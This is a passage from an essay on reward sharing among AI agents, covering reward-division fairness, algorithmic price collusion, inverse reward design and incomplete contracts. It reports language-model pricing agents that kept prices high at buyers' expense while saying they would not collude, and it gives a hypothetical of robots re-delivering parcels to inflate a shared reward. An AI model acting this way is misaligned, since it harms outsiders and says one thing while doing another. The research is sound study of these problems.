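Willis and colleagues show how hard such an agreement can be with a game they call Scaled-PD, in which they multiply agent 1's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma by three. Mutual cooperation then gives the agents 9 and 3. (They also reduce one of agent 1's payoffs by a tiny amount, so that cooperation increases the total.)

Agent 1 has to give up half of its reward to make cooperation dominant, but 1/18 of its reward is enough to motivate agent 2. The remaining 8/18, worth 4 when both cooperate, is not needed as an incentive for anyone. Agent 1 cannot keep it, because it would then gain by defecting. The table shows four ways to divide the total.

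| Method | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 receives the remaining 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 5 |
| A third party divides the remaining 4 | 8 | 4 |
| In proportion to the original rewards | 9 | 3 |

Willis and colleagues suggest measuring fairness with the Shapley value, which is the average amount an agent adds by joining the group, taken over every order in which the agents could join. The figures here assume that an agent on its own would get the same reward as it does under mutual defection. In the third method, an additional player called the "lawyer" receives the remaining reward and divides it among agents that cooperated. In this example, the lawyer is instructed to bring agent 1's total as close as possible to twice agent 2's. This lets agent 1 recover some of its reward without gaining a reason to defect.

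All four divisions have the same sum, so a designer who cares only about the sum has no reason to prefer any of them. Which division seems fair also depends on why agent 1's rewards are three times as large. Its owner has an argument for a larger share if agent 1 really produces three times as much, but not if the owner merely chose a smaller unit, and the rewards look the same in both cases.

### People outside the sum

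Agents can agree on units and a fair division and still harm people whose interests are not in the sum. Willis and colleagues acknowledge this and give collusion between firms as an example.

A market model shows how much high prices can harm buyers. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used it to study Q-learners in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used a version of it to study language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. In the model, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to supply, and buyers choose one or buy nothing. The table, calculated from Fish and colleagues' demand formula, shows what happens if both sellers charge the same price. Buyers' surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay.

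| Price | When sellers would choose it | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | If they maximised the total | 0 | 117.6 | 117.6 |
| 1.47 | If each maximised its own profit | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.62 | If each kept 75% of its profit and gave 25% to the other | 56.2 | 57.5 | 113.7 |
| 1.92 | If both maximised their joint profit | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

Reward exchange works as intended for the sellers, who earn more the more they share. But going from no sharing to a common reward earns them 22.9 more and leaves the buyers 38.8 worse off. Including the buyers in the sum would reverse the effect of sharing and push the price down to cost. The sellers would then earn nothing, although the total would be only 1.5 higher than at the ordinary competitive price of 1.47. Maximising the sum can therefore mean a large redistribution for a very small gain, even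 when everyone is included.

In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, each seller was a Q-learner that pursued its own profit and had no prosocial reward. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand, the number of sellers and the degree of uncertainty. However, Q-learners need a long and costly training period, and Fish and colleagues note that competitors could easily exploit them.

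Language models don't need this training. Fish and colleagues told each model to maximise its user's long-run profit and gave it the prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods. The models could communicate only through prices, and the instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also a computer program. Each run lasted 300 periods, and the researchers did 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions for GPT-4.

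Prices were above the competitive level with both sets of instructions. One set included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales, and the average price was 1.69. The other included an instruction not to undermine profitability, which led to even higher prices and near-monopoly profits. With this second set, the newer model GPT-5.2 charged 1.79 on average and earned 27.19 per seller, compared with 22.29 at the competitive price and 33.75 for a monopoly.

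To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers replaced a model's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Its next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by almost the same amount. Avoiding price wars is therefore part of the reason prices stayed high, although the researchers also erased the model's other notes at the same time, which could have affected its prices.

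Pricing agents do not always keep prices high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Language models sustained high prices when they set a new price every period and saw the full price history. When they instead, every 25 periods, chose a range of prices and a probability for each, based on a summary of past results, prices moved towards the competitive level. Most conventional learning algorithms also reached that level, sometimes only after millions of periods. Bichler and colleagues add that earlier results with Q-learners depend on how the algorithms explore and on whether all sellers use the same algorithm.

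Agents can also avoid competing without agreeing on a price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language models selling several products divided the market between them. These experiments show that agents pursuing only their own profit can learn to cooperate at outsiders' expense. They do not show that prosocial rewards cause collusion, though the market model suggests that sharing profits would give agents a further reason to collude.

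### Treating a written reward as evidence

Even if the sum includes everyone, each reward in it may be wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should therefore treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as a definition of it.

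Their example is a robot whose designer wants it to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the robot on maps with only dirt and grass and forgets that it might encounter lava. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well where they test them. In symbols,

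P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the true rewards that could explain it. Suppose it considers two possibilities, that lava is harmless or that entering it costs 100. Both would lead to the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the written reward is equally likely in either case. If the agent thought the possibilities equally likely at first, it still does.

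The agent then chooses the route that does best under the worst of the plausible rewards. In simulations, it avoided lava much more often than an agent that followed the written reward literally. It did so even when its sensors had no category for lava, though less reliably if it first had to classify the ground as dirt, grass or target.

The method has limits. A cautious agent also avoids good things the designer did not think of, such as a pot of gold. The method assumes that the true reward is among those the agent considers, and it uses a simple model of how designers make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that agents will also need to ask their designers questions.

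On this view, a reward designed for one robot can be poor evidence of how its principal would want other robots to behave when they share it. Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot alone and then rewards it for each parcel it delivers. Under reward exchange, other robots also learn to increase that reward, and they might return delivered parcels to the depot so that the first robot can deliver them again. The designer never had to consider such help when choosing the reward.

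Adding rewards together does not cancel their errors either. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot treats them all as evidence of one true reward, so each can help correct the others. In a group with several principals, the rewards describe different people's interests, so two rewards can disagree without either being wrong. An agent would have to infer each principal's true reward separately before adding them up. It would also face more uncertainty. If each of ten designers has an independent 10% chance of not having considered a new situation, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of their rewards fails to account for it. A group that always planned for the worst case might then do very little.

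### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts. An ideal contract would specify what a person receives for every action in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that real contracts fall short because people can't foresee everything, writing down every case is expensive, and a court may be unable to verify what happened. Sometimes the parties also deliberately postpone a decision until they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel in reward design for each reason, and argue that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

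People can work under incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box moved across a room, and someone later puts a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, knowing that breaking it could lead to a claim for damages, a bad reputation or guilt. A robot that gets the same reward per box has no such reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need to predict which actions a community would condemn and count those actions as losses. They don't recommend building in one community's values, since whether a broken vase matters depends on the situation. If the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, perhaps nobody would care.

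Reward exchange makes up for something missing from one agent's reward if another agent's reward includes it. Suppose agent 1's reward rises by 1 when it takes a route that breaks a vase belonging to principal 2, and agent 2's reward falls by 5. Agent 1 takes the route if it considers only its own reward. If each agent keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other, agent 1 avoids the vase as long as s is below 5/6. But if neither reward includes the vase, no amount of sharing will protect it.

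The pricing experiments show the same gap. A manager told to maximise profit would normally understand that this does not include fixing prices with competitors. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it said no, but it still set prices in a way that was consistent with collusion. An agent can therefore know a rule and fail to apply it to its own behaviour. The rule may also be unclear, since Bichler and colleagues avoid calling such high prices "collusion" because the word has a specific legal meaning.

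### Rewarding only what can be measured

A reward can also do harm by drawing effort away from work that it does not measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a 1991 model of this problem by Holmstrom and the economist Paul Milgrom. In the model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Higher pay for the measured tasks leads the worker to neglect the others, so the employer may do better by tying pay less closely to results. For example, a school might pay teachers a fixed salary because a bonus for test scores would encourage them to spend time on test preparation instead of creative problem-solving.

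Sharing rewards means agents can be rewarded for some work that isn't measured. A warehouse robot that clears the aisles gets no direct reward for it, but the other robots can then deliver more parcels. If it receives a share of their rewards, it has a reason to keep the aisles clear. Without sharing, the designer would have to notice this task and reward it separately.

But sharing rewards may harm work that affects nobody's reward. Suppose the robot has a spare hour, which it normally spends checking goods for damage. The checks are worth 8 to customers but earn no reward. If it cleared the aisles instead, the other robots would earn 6 more. Without sharing, neither task affects its reward, so training gives it no reason to abandon the checks. With sharing, it learns to clear the aisles. The group's total reward rises by 6, but customers lose checks worth 8.

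Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is harder to apply to a program than to a teacher. Multiplying an agent's whole reward by 0.1 doesn't change which behaviour is best for it, so a designer can weaken the reward only relative to something else, such as a penalty for departing from a trusted policy. If that policy includes checking for damage, a large enough penalty would preserve the checks, but the robots would also learn less about helping one another.

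Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also give the example of a garage that pays mechanics for completed repairs, which encourages them to recommend unnecessary ones. If the mechanics pooled this pay, an honest mechanic would profit from a colleague's false diagnosis and have less reason to report it.

### A partial solution or a relocated problem

Reward sharing solves a real problem, even if others remain. Two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma would defect even if their rewards were perfectly specified, because the conflict between them does not come from a specification error. Sharing removes that conflict and makes each agent take account of harm that appears in a co-player's reward, as with the vase. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend rewarding a single agent for the wider results of its work as well as for its specific task.

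The argument against sharing rewards is that it turns the problem into one of choosing what to sum, and gives every agent a reason to act on any mistake in that choice. Suppose agent 1's reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma omits a side effect. When agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 still records a gain of 3, but the help also causes damage worth 5, so principal 1 actually loses 2. The table shows what each principal actually gets, including transfers, if the agents keep 70% of their recorded rewards when they share.

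| Arrangement | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, with or without the error | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sharing, with the error | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sharing, with the error corrected | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4 |

Without sharing, both agents defect. The error does no harm because agent 2 has no reason to provide the damaging help, so correcting the reward gains nothing. With sharing, both agents cooperate, which raises the recorded total from 2 to 6 but lowers the real total from 2 to 1. If principal 1 then corrects the reward, agent 1 continues to cooperate but agent 2 stops, which is the best outcome for the two principals together.

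Both positions therefore describe real effects, and which matters more depends on the size and type of error. If the omitted damage were worth less than 4, sharing would improve the real total even without a correction. Sharing also moves some of the weight on a faulty reward from agent 1 to its co-players, without changing the total weight. This helps if agent 1 was the one likely to act on the error, but makes things worse if the co-players have more opportunities to do so, as in this example.

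Sharing can also make an error harder to correct. In the table, principal 2 gets 3 while the error remains and 2.8 after the correction, so it has a reason to refuse the correction. Principal 1 gains 3.2 from the correction, so it could compensate principal 2 and still benefit. But as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out, an existing contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over a new one. The principals could agree in advance that each may correct its own agent's reward at any time, but they would then need a way to tell a genuine correction from an attempt to gain a larger share.
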